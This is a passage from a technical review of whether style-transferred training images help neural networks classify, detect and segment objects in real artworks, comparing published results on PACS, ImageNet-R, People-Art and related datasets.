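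*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, argues that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. The paper compares three ways of choosing them, and the table shows the PACS averages for a ResNet-50 with plain training.

| Settings chosen on | PACS average |
|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 85.7% |
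| Each training domain in turn, after training on the others | 83.3% |
| Validation images from the test domain | 87.1% |

They don't consider the last option a valid way to compare methods. To limit its advantage, they allowed only 20 combinations of settings and didn't use the test domain to decide when to stop training. It still scored 1.4 points higher than the first option.

The first option is legitimate, but it could lead to applying stylisation too rarely. Validation images from the training domains look like the training images, so they do little to show which networks handle new styles well. Somavarapu's group chose its settings this way and used p = 0.1, but in its own results sketches did better at p = 0.5 (80.4%, against 78.9% with painting styles at p = 0.1).

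Holding out each training domain in turn for testing is closer to the real problem, because each test involves an unfamiliar style. But this method did worst in the comparison, and it is impossible when all the training images are photographs from one source. Another option is to choose p on a different dataset that includes artworks. How well this works depends on how similar the two datasets are. Cappio Borlino's values of 0.9 for PACS and 0.1 for Office-Home suggest that a value that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another.

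It is often unclear how much this problem affects published results on stylisation. Cappio Borlino's group used validation images from the training domains to select its networks, but doesn't say how it chose p. Eisenhardt's group chose the 80:20 mix and the number of copies in preliminary experiments. If those experiments used the real street scenes, StyleMixDG's scores will be somewhat too high.

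*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several unseen domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. On DomainNet and another large dataset, adding test domains reduced the advantage of choosing settings on the test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone with a practical task can more simply collect a small labelled set of the pictures in question. A few hundred labelled cartoons would be enough to compare several values of p, as long as the final test used different cartoons.

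## Measured gains in classifying real artworks

Cappio Borlino and colleagues ran the most controlled test of restyling on real artworks. They trained the same networks on PACS with and without AdaIN, keeping the rest of the training the same, including random flips and crops. The table shows accuracy on each kind of artwork after training on the other three domains.

| | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
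|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 66.8% | 70.9% | 59.8% |
| AlexNet with stylisation | 72.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-18 with stylisation | 82.7% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Restyling helped in all six comparisons. With ResNet-18, it cut errors by 24% on paintings, 16% on cartoons and 44% on sketches. ResNet-18 and AlexNet both gained about five points on paintings, but AlexNet gained only 1.6 points on cartoons, not much more than the variation between runs.

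The gains on Office-Home were smaller. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% on the Art domain and from 47.0% to 52.3% on clip art. One reason may be that Cappio Borlino's group stylised only 10% of the images there, compared with 90% on PACS. Somavarapu and colleagues reached similar accuracies (59.9% on Art and 49.9% on clip art), but they compared these with other methods, not plain training. In both studies, the network still misclassified about two in five pictures in the Art domain.

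Some of the gain on paintings may have little to do with style. Cappio Borlino and colleagues also tried Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. When they blended the features of the images instead of the pixels, ResNet-18 reached 81.2% on paintings, not far below the 82.7% with stylisation. On sketches, the same method reached only 69.7%, compared with 81.6%. The gain on sketches is therefore better evidence that restyling itself matters. (MixStyle, which blends only the style statistics, also helped less on sketches than repainting did.)

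The size of these gains also depends on the baseline. EFDMix lost most of its advantage under DomainBed's stricter procedure. Cappio Borlino's group didn't use that procedure, so the gains it reported might shrink under it too.

### Comparison with more elaborate methods

Stylisation is a simple addition to training, and much of the research on domain generalisation has gone into more complicated methods. Cappio Borlino and colleagues tested four of them with and without restyled images:

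- **Rotation** gives the network a second task, recognising the angle of a rotated image.
- **DG-MMLD** sorts the training images into clusters, then learns features that don't reveal which cluster an image belongs to.
- **Epi-FCR** trains each half of the network alongside a partner that is badly suited to the current images.
- **DDAIG** trains a second network to alter images so that their class stays recognisable but a domain classifier gets their domain wrong.

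The table gives ResNet-18's average accuracy on PACS paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| | Without stylisation | With stylisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Rotation | 75.7% | 80.5% |
| DG-MMLD | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Epi-FCR | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| DDAIG | 74.5% | 79.8% |

All four methods beat plain training by 1.8 to 4.6 points when none used stylisation, but none did when stylisation was added to all of them. With AlexNet and no stylisation, three of the four beat plain training and DDAIG did worse. When stylisation was added, only Rotation matched plain training, at 73.7% against 73.6%. On Office-Home, plain training with stylisation also had the highest average, though it led DG-MMLD by only 0.3 points.

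These methods may teach a network much the same thing as stylisation, which would leave them little to add. They may also have needed retuning. Cappio Borlino and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers for three of the methods, and used restyled images only in the last stage of Epi-FCR because its earlier stages have to keep the domains separate. A better combination may therefore exist. But beating only a baseline trained without stylisation is weak evidence that a new method is worth the extra complexity.

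### How much of the sketch gain comes from colour

Restyling changes an image's colours as well as its textures, but changing colours at random takes much less computation. Random colour changes should be especially useful for recognising PACS sketches, which are black lines on a white background, because a network that relies on colour will do badly on them regardless of what it has learned about texture.

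Somavarapu and colleagues provide the best control. They trained ResNet-18 on PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons in three ways, then tested it on sketches. Colour jitter randomly changes an image's colours.

| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.7% |
| Colour jitter, flips and crops | 71.9% |
| The same, with stylisation | 78.9% |

Stylisation accounted for 7.0 points of the 13.2-point total gain, and the ordinary augmentations accounted for the other 6.2. Most of that 6.2 probably came from colour jitter, because the plain ResNet-18 that Cappio Borlino's group trained with flips and crops but no colour jitter scored only 67.0% on sketches.

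The same comparison suggests that the 14.6-point gain on sketches in the first table overstates the benefit of stylisation. Against a baseline with colour jitter, the gain might have been nearer ten points. That is still large, and it fits the results of Eisenhardt and colleagues on street scenes, where stylisation with 10,000 paintings clearly beat random colour changes.

Somavarapu and colleagues report this control only for sketches, so it is harder to say how much of the gain on paintings comes from colour. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) suggests that colour could account for a good part of it. The paper's procedure for choosing augmentations selected changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue for PACS. With AlexNet, these four changes helped most on paintings and sketches, without any style transfer.

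Small differences between stylisation studies are also hard to interpret. When Somavarapu and colleagues retrained AdaIN on ImageNet photographs and the PACS training domains, average accuracy over all four domains fell by only about a point. But accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.3% on paintings and from 79.9% to 77.6% on sketches, and rose slightly on cartoons. They hadn't tuned the retrained version, so a gain or loss of two or three points on one kind of artwork may depend on how well the stylising network is set up.

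### Training on photographs alone

In the usual PACS test, the training set includes labelled artworks, which help the network a lot because they contain simplified outlines and unusual proportions that restyled photographs lack. In the experiments by Cappio Borlino's group, these artworks also supplied many of the styles used for style transfer.

Classifying artworks is much harder without labelled artworks to train on. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a plain ResNet-18 trained only on PACS photographs averaged 34% on the three kinds of artwork. The plain ResNet-18 in the tables above averaged 73%, because it trained on two of the three kinds before being tested on the third. Its larger training set explains some of the difference, but artworks in one medium evidently help a lot in recognising those in another. Even EFDMix, the best style-mixing method in Zhang's study, closed less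 than a quarter of the gap.

Thomas and Kovashka took their styles from the test domain and aimed to use as few as ten unlabelled artworks. They assumed that most pictures in a medium follow one of a few typical styles, so a small, well-chosen set could represent the rest. One version of their method trains a separate style-transfer network for each of ten typical artworks. The other uses AdaIN, with ten randomly chosen artworks for each photograph. Both versions use gradient reversal, as in Brochu's experiment, to push the classifier towards features that are the same in original and restyled photographs.

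The separate networks produced much better sketches than AdaIN, but training one for every style is slow. Thomas and Kovashka tested both versions on several collections, including a new one of photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches. They report better results than existing domain adaptation methods, some of which need thousands of unlabelled pictures from the test domain.

Accuracy was much lower on PACS cartoons than on sketches, even when the styles came from the test domain, which suggests a limit to restyling. Thomas and Kovashka designed the method for domains that differ mainly in style, but cartoons often change an object's shape too, while a photograph of an elephant restyled with a cartoon's colours keeps the proportions of a real elephant.

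Wang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization*, restyle photographs without using any artworks. Their network passes each photograph through several branches, each of which applies a convolution, standardises the result, rescales it with a learned mean and standard deviation, and turns it back into a picture. This is close to AdaIN, with learned values in place of a painting's statistics. But each position has its own values, so a branch can change the layout as well as the style. The finished picture is a randomly weighted mixture of the branches' outputs.

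The restyling network and the classifier train in turn, with opposing objectives. The restyling network learns to make pictures whose features share as little as possible with those of the original photograph, while the classifier learns to give similar features to all pictures of a class, restyled or not. Since the restyling network could most easily meet its objective by removing the object, an extra loss limits how far the restyled pictures of a class can drift from the originals. Wang and colleagues report that this method beat earlier ones for training on a single PACS domain. *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021), which restyles features instead of pictures, also reports a notable gain on sketches after training on photographs.

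For sketches, turning the photographs into line drawings may work better than transferring styles. *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches* (2022) does this by extracting the edges of objects. Its networks were trained on a large collection of photographs with many more classes than PACS. When predictions were limited to the seven PACS classes, accuracy on PACS sketches was 42.2% with plain training and 62.7% with edge drawings. On Sketchy, another sketch collection, accuracy rose from 12.4% to 42.6%. In a separate comparison on PACS, the edge method beat several general methods, including that of Wang and colleagues, by a large margin.

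This works well for sketches because they consist of little more than edges. It would probably help less with paintings, where colour and shading carry more of the information.

The same experiment shows that recognising objects is much easier when networks choose from a short list of answers, as in PACS. When the networks could choose among all the classes they had learned, accuracy on PACS sketches fell from 42.2% to 11.6% with plain training, and from 62.7% to 24.7% with edge drawings. Cataloguing a museum's drawings would be more like this harder task.

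### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R is a larger test of training on photographs alone. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with various kinds of augmentation, then tested them on the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 58.9% |
| Style transfer | 58.5% |
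| DeepAugment | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% |
| Plain ResNet-152 | 58.7% |

Style transfer lowered the error by 5.4 points on pictures made by people, using restyled photographs that were made without using anything from the test set. The gain was far smaller than on PACS sketches, and the network still misclassified more than half of the renditions.

AugMix did almost as well without using a style image. It combines simple operations at random, such as shifting the image or reducing the number of colour levels. So the improvement on ImageNet-R doesn't depend on brushstrokes or a painter's choice of colours. Speckle noise, which randomly brightens or darkens individual pixels, helped much less, so the kind of distortion matters.

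AugMix and DeepAugment seem to help in different ways. Separately, they lowered the error by 5.0 and 6.1 points, and together they lowered it by 10.7, nearly the sum. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results for AugMix combined with style transfer, which might have worked about as well.

A bigger network is another alternative to style transfer. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and without any special augmentation it did about as well as ResNet-50 with style transfer. Augmentation still helped larger networks. ResNeXt-101, with 88 million parameters, had an error of 57.5% after plain training and 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix.

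This test doesn't separate photographs from art perfectly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish photographs from renditions and ran them on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. They found that at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images (about 5,000) are renditions and at least 5% of ImageNet-R's images are photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet are therefore not quite trained on photographs alone, and ImageNet-R is a little easier than it should be. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference between two networks trained on the same photographs.

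### When the training set already contains paintings

The case for restyled photographs is weaker where thousands of labelled paintings are available, as they often are at museums and on art websites. In *Can We Teach Computers to Understand Art?*, Badea, Florea and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet-34 to sort paintings from the WikiArt website into 26 genres, such as landscape, portrait and still life. They then added photographs of cityscapes, landscapes and portraits to the training set, some of them restyled. They used two restyling methods: the slow optimisation method of Gatys and colleagues, and an older one that copies local contrast at several levels of detail without a neural network.

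The columns show how many paintings per genre the network could train on. Genres with fewer paintings than the limit contributed all they had.

| Added to the paintings | Up to 250 | Up to 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.1% | 35.7% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary photographs | 25.3% | 38.2% | 61.7% |
| Artistic photographs | 26.7% | 39.3% | 61.6% |
| Artistic photographs, neural style transfer | 26.3% | 39.9% | 61.6% |
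| Artistic photographs, older style transfer | 26.6% | 39.8% | 61.7% |

Adding photographs to the training set helped when it contained few paintings, but restyling the photographs made hardly any difference. When the training set contained all the paintings, adding photographs didn't help, whether or not they were restyled. Repeated runs with the full set varied by about 0.3 points, so the differences in the last column are too small to be meaningful. Badea and colleagues conclude that style transfer doesn't transfer "style" in the sense art historians use the word.

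That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The network trained on paintings from the same movements as the test paintings, so it could learn directly how painters depict things. Only three of the 26 genres received photographs. Recognising genre may also depend less on texture than recognising objects does, since a landscape and a portrait differ in their whole layout. The experiment gives good reason not to spend weeks restyling photographs when there are enough labelled paintings, but it is weaker evidence about a recogniser that has never trained on art.

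Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the case where restyling should help. Badea and colleagues removed all cubist and naive paintings from the training set and tested the network on them. Accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 61.6% on the usual mixture of styles. Some of this drop occurred because these movements are harder to classify, as the network also did poorly on them when they were included in training. The researchers didn't test whether restyled pictures would reduce the drop.

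More recent work on paintings also leaves it unclear whether style transfer improves classification. *ST-SACLF* (Vijendran, Li and colleagues, 2024) used AdaIN to make extra training images for Kaokore, a collection of faces from Japanese paintings, to help a network identify each person's status, such as noble or warrior. Each extra image took its content and style from paintings of the same class, and common and rare classes received different numbers of extra images. The best ResNet-50 trained this way reached 87.2%, compared with 89.0% for a rival method that trained for longer and didn't use style transfer.

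Vijendran and colleagues also changed the network's design and tuned its settings carefully, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the restyled images. In ten of the mixtures they tried, accuracy ranged from 76.8% to 79.9%, with no steady rise as they added more restyled copies. One would expect this if restyling adds little once the training and test pictures come from the same collection. Taking styles from the same class would also limit the effect of restyling, because those styles are less varied.

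### Large pretrained models

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are still standard tests, but recent studies mostly use them on much larger models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses both to study methods that adjust CLIP as it classifies new pictures. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports 87.8% on ImageNet-R and 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch for a large version of OpenAI's CLIP. Its own model, which adds training on edited images and long captions, reaches 89.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 46.8% for the best augmented ResNet-50 in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues.

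The stylisation experiments on artworks described above used networks with no pretraining on anything larger than ImageNet, so they don't show whether stylisation would improve a model like CLIP. The closest evidence comes from street scenes, where Eisenhardt's recipe also helped a vision transformer. CLIP may have less to gain on art, because in Burgert and colleagues' tests it already depended on texture much less than the older ResNet-50 did.

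CLIP's advantage on art comes largely from having art in its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected 57 million photographs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and trained a smaller CLIP model on them from scratch. It averaged 22.0% on seven test sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, the average rose to 40.5%, with almost no change on photographs. Training on photographs alone left the model at about the same disadvantage at every dataset size they tried, from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs is unlikely to remove it.

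Earlier results on ImageNet-R fit this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many labelled images lowered ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowered ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. The Instagram collection was far larger, but Instagram also has plenty of art, which ImageNet's annotators tried to exclude.

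Training on art can help even when some of it is in a different medium from the test pictures. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of domains and found that more varied mixtures worked better on an unseen domain. Clip art and sketches were each the most useful addition for recognising the other, much as cartoon styles were the most useful for sketches in the PACS experiments. But even the most varied mixtures didn't match a model trained on similar pictures from the test domain.

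## Measured gains in finding people and objects in real artworks

Researchers measure how well a detector's boxes fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. To score a detector, researchers go through its boxes from most to least confident and track precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of people found so far. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all levels of recall. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. AP75 requires 0.75, which allows a sideways shift of only a seventh of the width. Plain AP is averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is much stricter than AP50.

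### Training on StyleCOCO

Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021), in *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*, tried to find people in artworks with a detector trained only on photographs. They first reused the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on Stylized-ImageNet as the detector's backbone, the part that turns an image into features. This gave no significant improvement over a backbone trained on ordinary ImageNet. They don't report the scores, so the reason is unclear. The backbone may have kept learning while the detector trained, and lost some of what it had gained from stylised photographs.

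Kadish and colleagues then restyled the detector's own training images. These came from COCO, a collection of 123,287 everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They kept the photographs that contained people and applied AdaIN to each one at full strength, using a random painting from Painter by Numbers. AdaIN leaves objects roughly where they were, so the original boxes still fit. The resulting dataset, StyleCOCO, has 58,672 training images with 239,845 labelled people, and 2,688 validation images.

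The detector was Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its bounding box. Its backbone was a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, with three of its five groups of layers kept fixed. Training lasted up to 15 epochs, with the stylised validation images used to decide when to stop. No pictures from People-Art, the test collection, were used to train the detector.

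The detector reached an AP50 of 68% on People-Art, compared with an earlier best of 58%. Its AP75 was only 33%, so many of its boxes were in roughly the right place but didn't fit well.

Kadish and colleagues also trained seven detectors on increasing numbers of stylised photographs, doubling from 1,000 to 32,000 and then using all 58,672. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 10,000 images and slowly after that. Every detector trained on more than 4,000 images beat the earlier results. Between 32,000 images and the full set, AP50 fell by 0.4 points while AP75 rose by 2.0, so the last 27,000 images mostly helped the detector place its boxes more precisely.

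### How much of the gain came from stylisation

Kadish and colleagues improved on the earlier best by ten points, but they changed much more than the style of the training images. Westlake and colleagues' detector, which shared the earlier best with one other system, used Fast R-CNN (the predecessor of Faster R-CNN) with the older VGG-16 backbone. Westlake and colleagues trained it on about 2,400 labelled people in People-Art, whereas StyleCOCO has about a hundred times as many.

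Differences like these can change a score by several points. Westlake's group raised its validation score from 44% to 50% by changing which background regions the detector trained on. On a separate set of Picasso paintings, the YOLO detector scored 53% after training on photographs, while the group's Fast R-CNN detectors scored at most 45%, even after training on artworks.

Kadish and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to train the same detector on the original COCO photographs. Springstein and Althaus (2022) include this control for a different detector in *Semi-supervised Human Pose Estimation in Art-historical Images*. They used DETR, a transformer that outputs a fixed number of boxes directly, with a ResNet-50 backbone. Every version started from a DETR already trained on COCO and was trained for another 200,000 steps. They made two stylised copies of each photograph,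 using a newer style-transfer method than AdaIN but again taking the styles from Painter by Numbers.

Some versions also used unlabelled artworks from a set of about 319,000. A second copy of the detector, the teacher, marks the people in a lightly altered artwork, and the detector being trained must find the same people in a heavily altered version. Training uses only the teacher's confident predictions. The table gives the results on People-Art.

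| Training images | AP50 | AP |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| COCO, half stylised | 61.1% | 36.9% |
| COCO, all stylised | 62.6% | 37.3% |
| COCO photographs and unlabelled artworks | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| COCO, all stylised, and unlabelled artworks | 63.3% | 38.5% |
| Labelled artworks | 72.8% | 42.8% |
| Labelled and unlabelled artworks | 73.8% | 44.3% |

With the same detector and amount of training, stylisation raised AP50 by 11.5 points. This is the best evidence that restyling photographs helps a detector on real artworks. Stylising half the images gave most of the gain. Using unlabelled artworks alone helped nearly as much as stylisation, but combining them with stylisation added only 0.7 points, so the detector seems to learn much the same thing from both methods.

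These results also help estimate how much stylisation contributed to Kadish's score. The fairest earlier comparison is probably Westlake's detector tuned on photographs, which scored 43%, because neither it nor Kadish's detector trained on labelled artworks. Kadish's detector scored 25 points higher. If stylisation added about 12 of those points, as it did for DETR, the newer detector and larger training set account for the other 13. The estimate is rough because the detectors and style-transfer methods differ, and Springstein's group used sharper copies of the People-Art pictures.

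Fiani, Puglisi and Napoli, in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness for Cross-Depiction Through Neural Style Transfer*, included the plain-photograph control but tested only on stylised photographs. They trained a Faster R-CNN to find 20 kinds of object. Its AP50 on lightly stylised photographs rose from 31.8% to 54.9% when they added stylised photographs to its training data. That is twice the gain that Springstein's group measured on real artworks. The studies differ in other ways too, but one would expect a larger gain when the same process produces the training and test images. In one test, the detector did nearly as well on new styles, averaging about 56% on the eight styles it had trained on and 53% on four others.

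Restyled photographs are still used as test images. *SDPose* (2025), a paper on locating people's joints, restyles COCO's validation photographs as Monet paintings, Japanese prints and colour sketches. It also tests on real artworks.

### Where the detector fails

Kadish and colleagues reviewed their detector's mistakes and found that it missed people in highly abstract pictures and stick figures in another picture. In crowded scenes it missed some people and drew very inaccurate boxes around others, and in one picture the boxes were scattered almost at random. It also did poorly on *At the Shore*, a Japanese print by Kiyokata Kaburagi.

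They attribute the failures on abstract figures to the fact that style transfer changes the colour and texture of people in a photograph but hardly changes their shape, so the detector has never trained on a distorted body labelled "person". They suspect that the choice of styles caused the failure on the Japanese print, because Painter by Numbers comes mostly from a website whose artists are largely European and North American.

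Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on a handful of pictures. Kadish and colleagues didn't measure accuracy for each style in People-Art, though they recommend doing so. A few of the detector's apparent mistakes were correct. It found a faint figure in one picture and an extra head in another, both of which the dataset's labellers had missed, so the 68% may be slightly too low.

### Compared with labelled artworks

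Labelled artworks train a better detector than stylised photographs do, even in much smaller numbers. In Springstein and Althaus's comparison, stylisation closed only about half of the gap between detectors trained on photographs and those trained on artworks. The artworks came from People-Art, whose training set has only about 1,300 labelled people.

Schneider and Vollmer (2023), in *Poses of People in Art*, found the same with other detectors. They trained eight on COCO photographs, then on People-Art, and all eight had an AP50 between 74% and 76%. They counted figures that are difficult to label, which Kadish's group had left out, so their test was probably harder. They also randomly varied colour, contrast and sharpness during training, which may have helped a little.

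They then added their own dataset, PoPArt. It has 2,454 pictures in 22 styles, from the 14th to the 20th century, with boxes around 10,749 figures. The best detector, which had a transformer backbone, reached 80.5% on People-Art. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 reached 77.0%, above the 68% that Kadish's group got from the same kind of detector with a larger backbone.

Stylisation looks much less useful on PoPArt's own test pictures. Springstein's group tested on an earlier version of PoPArt and got an AP50 of 30% after training on photographs, 35% after training on stylised photographs and 66% after training on PoPArt. But much of this gap probably comes from the labelling. The group marked at most four figures in each picture, so a detector lost points for correctly finding a fifth. The detector trained on photographs found most of the labelled figures, with an average recall of 80%, compared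 with 81% after stylisation and 85% after training on PoPArt.

Their results for locating joints, such as elbows and knees, support the same conclusion. A system that learned joints from PoPArt scored 28% when its person detector had trained on People-Art and 48% when the detector had trained on PoPArt as well. People-Art also consists of real artworks, so the 20-point gap has more to do with the labels than with differences between photographs and paintings.

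Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger dataset, *Human-Art*, with 50,000 pictures and about 123,000 labelled people. It shows how poorly detectors trained on photographs can do on artworks. The table gives the AP of a Faster R-CNN on some of the dataset's categories, before and after the team added the new pictures to its training data.

| | Trained on COCO | Trained on COCO and Human-Art |
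|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 2.6% | 48.8% |
| Cartoons | 8.8% | 37.9% |
| Japanese ukiyo-e prints | 12.7% | 51.9% |
| Oil paintings | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Photographs of dance | 17.0% | 46.6% |
| All categories | 12.0% | 44.2% |

The improvement must partly reflect unusual poses and differences in labelling, not only the addition of art to the training data. The detector trained on COCO did almost as badly on photographs of dancers as on oil paintings, and it improved more on the dancers. Its near-total failure on sketches is better evidence that depiction itself is a problem. Ju and colleagues didn't test stylised photographs, so their results don't show how much of this gap stylisation could close.

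Stylisation is more attractive for objects that have no labelled artworks. People-Art contains only people because Cai and colleagues found it difficult to collect artworks of headphones or beer mugs. Kadish and colleagues note that StyleCOCO's method could also supply training images for COCO's other 79 categories, though they tested it only on people.

Ahmad and Schich (2023), in *Toward cross-domain object detection in artwork images using improved YoloV5 and XGBoosting*, trained on more categories. They labelled 7,000 stylised images for ten kinds of object, including horses, umbrellas and trains, and report that their detector outperformed other methods on clip art, watercolours and comics. However, they also trained on unlabelled pictures from the test collections and gave extra weight to difficult examples, so the improvement can't be credited to stylisation alone.

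### Segmenting paintings

Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, is a stricter test than detection. In *Semantic Segmentation in Art Paintings*, Cohen, Newman and Shamir (2022) tested it on 718 paintings they had labelled by hand with 11 classes, such as person, horse and boat, plus background. Their training labels came from 8,362 photographs.

They collected another 5,677 unlabelled paintings from four art movements. For each movement, they used AdaIN to restyle the photographs in the styles of its paintings, and trained a separate network. To segment a new painting, they found the 500 collected paintings with the most similar Gram matrices. If 300 of these were Impressionist, the Impressionist network supplied 60% of the final prediction.

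A further step, domain confusion, trains each network to produce features that don't reveal whether they came from a photograph or a painting. During this step, Cohen and colleagues also used Permuted AdaIN to give the photographs' features the channel statistics of paintings. The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The "other movements" column covers eight movements, including Baroque and Cubism, whose paintings were not used in training.

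| | Realism | Impressionism | Post-Impressionism | Expressionism | Other movements | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 52.5% | 36.3% | 30.6% | 15.2% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 58.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 24.6% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
| Domain confusion | 62.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 24.4% | 41.4% | 43.9% |
| Both | 63.4% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 27.4% | 42.0% | 45.7% |

Stylisation improved results on every art movement, including those that supplied no styles. The overall gain of 7.7 points may slightly overstate the effect of stylisation, because the stylised version combined four networks and the baseline used one. Stylisation added only 1.8 points when domain confusion was already in use, so domain confusion seems to provide much of the same benefit, like the unlabelled artworks in Springstein's experiment.

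The results by movement also support Kadish's explanation of the failures. Expressionist painters often distort bodies and objects radically, and even the best version scored 27% on their work, compared with 63% on Realism. Expressionists also use unrealistic colours, so distorted shapes may not be the only reason for the low score.

The choice of styles mattered. When Cohen and colleagues drew styles from all four movements for every network, the overall score was 42.6%, lower than the 43.9% without stylisation. They blame the diversity of the paintings and argue that each network does better when it can specialise. This seems to conflict with the street-scene experiments by Eisenhardt and colleagues, in which a large, varied pool of styles worked best. But Cohen's networks already used statistics from real paintings during domain confusion, so random stylisation had less to add and its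 artefacts could still do harm.

In *Improving semantic segmentation of fine art images*, Heitzinger and Stork (2022) also trained a segmentation network on photographs restyled to look like paintings from several centuries. They report a large improvement in segmenting human figures in difficult paintings.

### Generated objects and larger pretrained detectors

Research on domain generalisation for object detection was still scarce in 2026, according to Hofmeijer and colleagues. Recent work on art has mostly turned to models already trained on huge collections of images and text.

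Diffusion models can make extra training images for kinds of object that are rare in labelled art. Sheta, Zinnen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation via Latent Diffusion Models for Detecting Smell-Related Objects*, worked with about 4,700 historical artworks in which people had labelled objects associated with smells, such as roses and lobsters. Some classes had fewer than 20 examples. The best method worked as follows:

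1. Cut each labelled object out of its painting and extract its edges.
2. Use ControlNet to generate a new object from those edges, with a prompt such as "oil painting of lobster on canvas".
3. Blend the new object into its original place in the painting.
4. For rare classes, generate many more objects, place them on blank canvases and let a diffusion model fill in the surroundings.

The new object takes its outline from a painting, unlike an object in a stylised photograph. Even so, the detector's AP rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.4%, and results varied by up to half a point between runs. Part of the gain may come simply from having more examples of rare objects. Three other methods, which used a diffusion model to repaint parts of the pictures, lowered the score to between 13.9% and 15.9%. Generating the images for the best method took 384 hours of graphics-card time.

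This is a harder setting for augmentation than Kadish's because the detector already had thousands of labelled artworks to train on. When Sheta and colleagues trained only on the images from the best method, AP was 4.1%, so the generated objects were a poor substitute for painted ones.

Large pretrained models can also do the detection. GLIP learns to match regions of an image with words, so a user can type the names of the objects to look for. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (Meyer, Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested it on People-Art without any special training on art. The team included two of the StyleCOCO researchers. GLIP's AP was 56%, compared with 36% for the StyleCOCO detector and 50% for the best detector that Schneider and Vollmer trained on labelled artworks. These figures come from different studies, but the 20-point lead over StyleCOCO is too large to dismiss. GLIP was trained on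 much broader data than COCO, so the comparison doesn't test whether stylisation would improve GLIP.

Meyer and colleagues then ran GLIP on 6,750 paintings from the National Gallery of Denmark, and it marked 109,145 objects. The accuracy is unknown because the gallery has no labelled boxes to check these against. In an earlier run with COCO's categories, GLIP labelled some old books as suitcases and a warrior's shield as a handbag. The researchers replaced those categories with 120 labels better suited to historical art. Stylising COCO would not have solved the problem of unsuitable categories.

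In *No Annotations for Object Detection in Art through Stable Diffusion*, Ramos, Gonthier and colleagues (2024) use a vision-language model to suggest which objects a painting contains and the image generator Stable Diffusion to locate them. The method needs no labelled boxes or further training of either model. On two collections of paintings, it beat earlier methods that learn from labels for whole pictures.

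## What stylised training teaches, and how far it carries to real artworks

Training on stylised photographs makes a network very good at recognising stylised photographs, but only a little better at recognising real artworks. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured both effects on 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. These included the three that Geirhos and colleagues trained with Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). The table gives the share of pictures for which each network's top prediction was correct. The "modern recipe" is a recent general-purpose training procedure that doesn't use SIN.

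| Training | Stylised photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| SIN only | 90.9% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 91.0% | 41.6% | 29.7% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 45.0% | 38.9% | 26.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.5% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Modern recipe | 38.4% | 41.6% | 28.4% |

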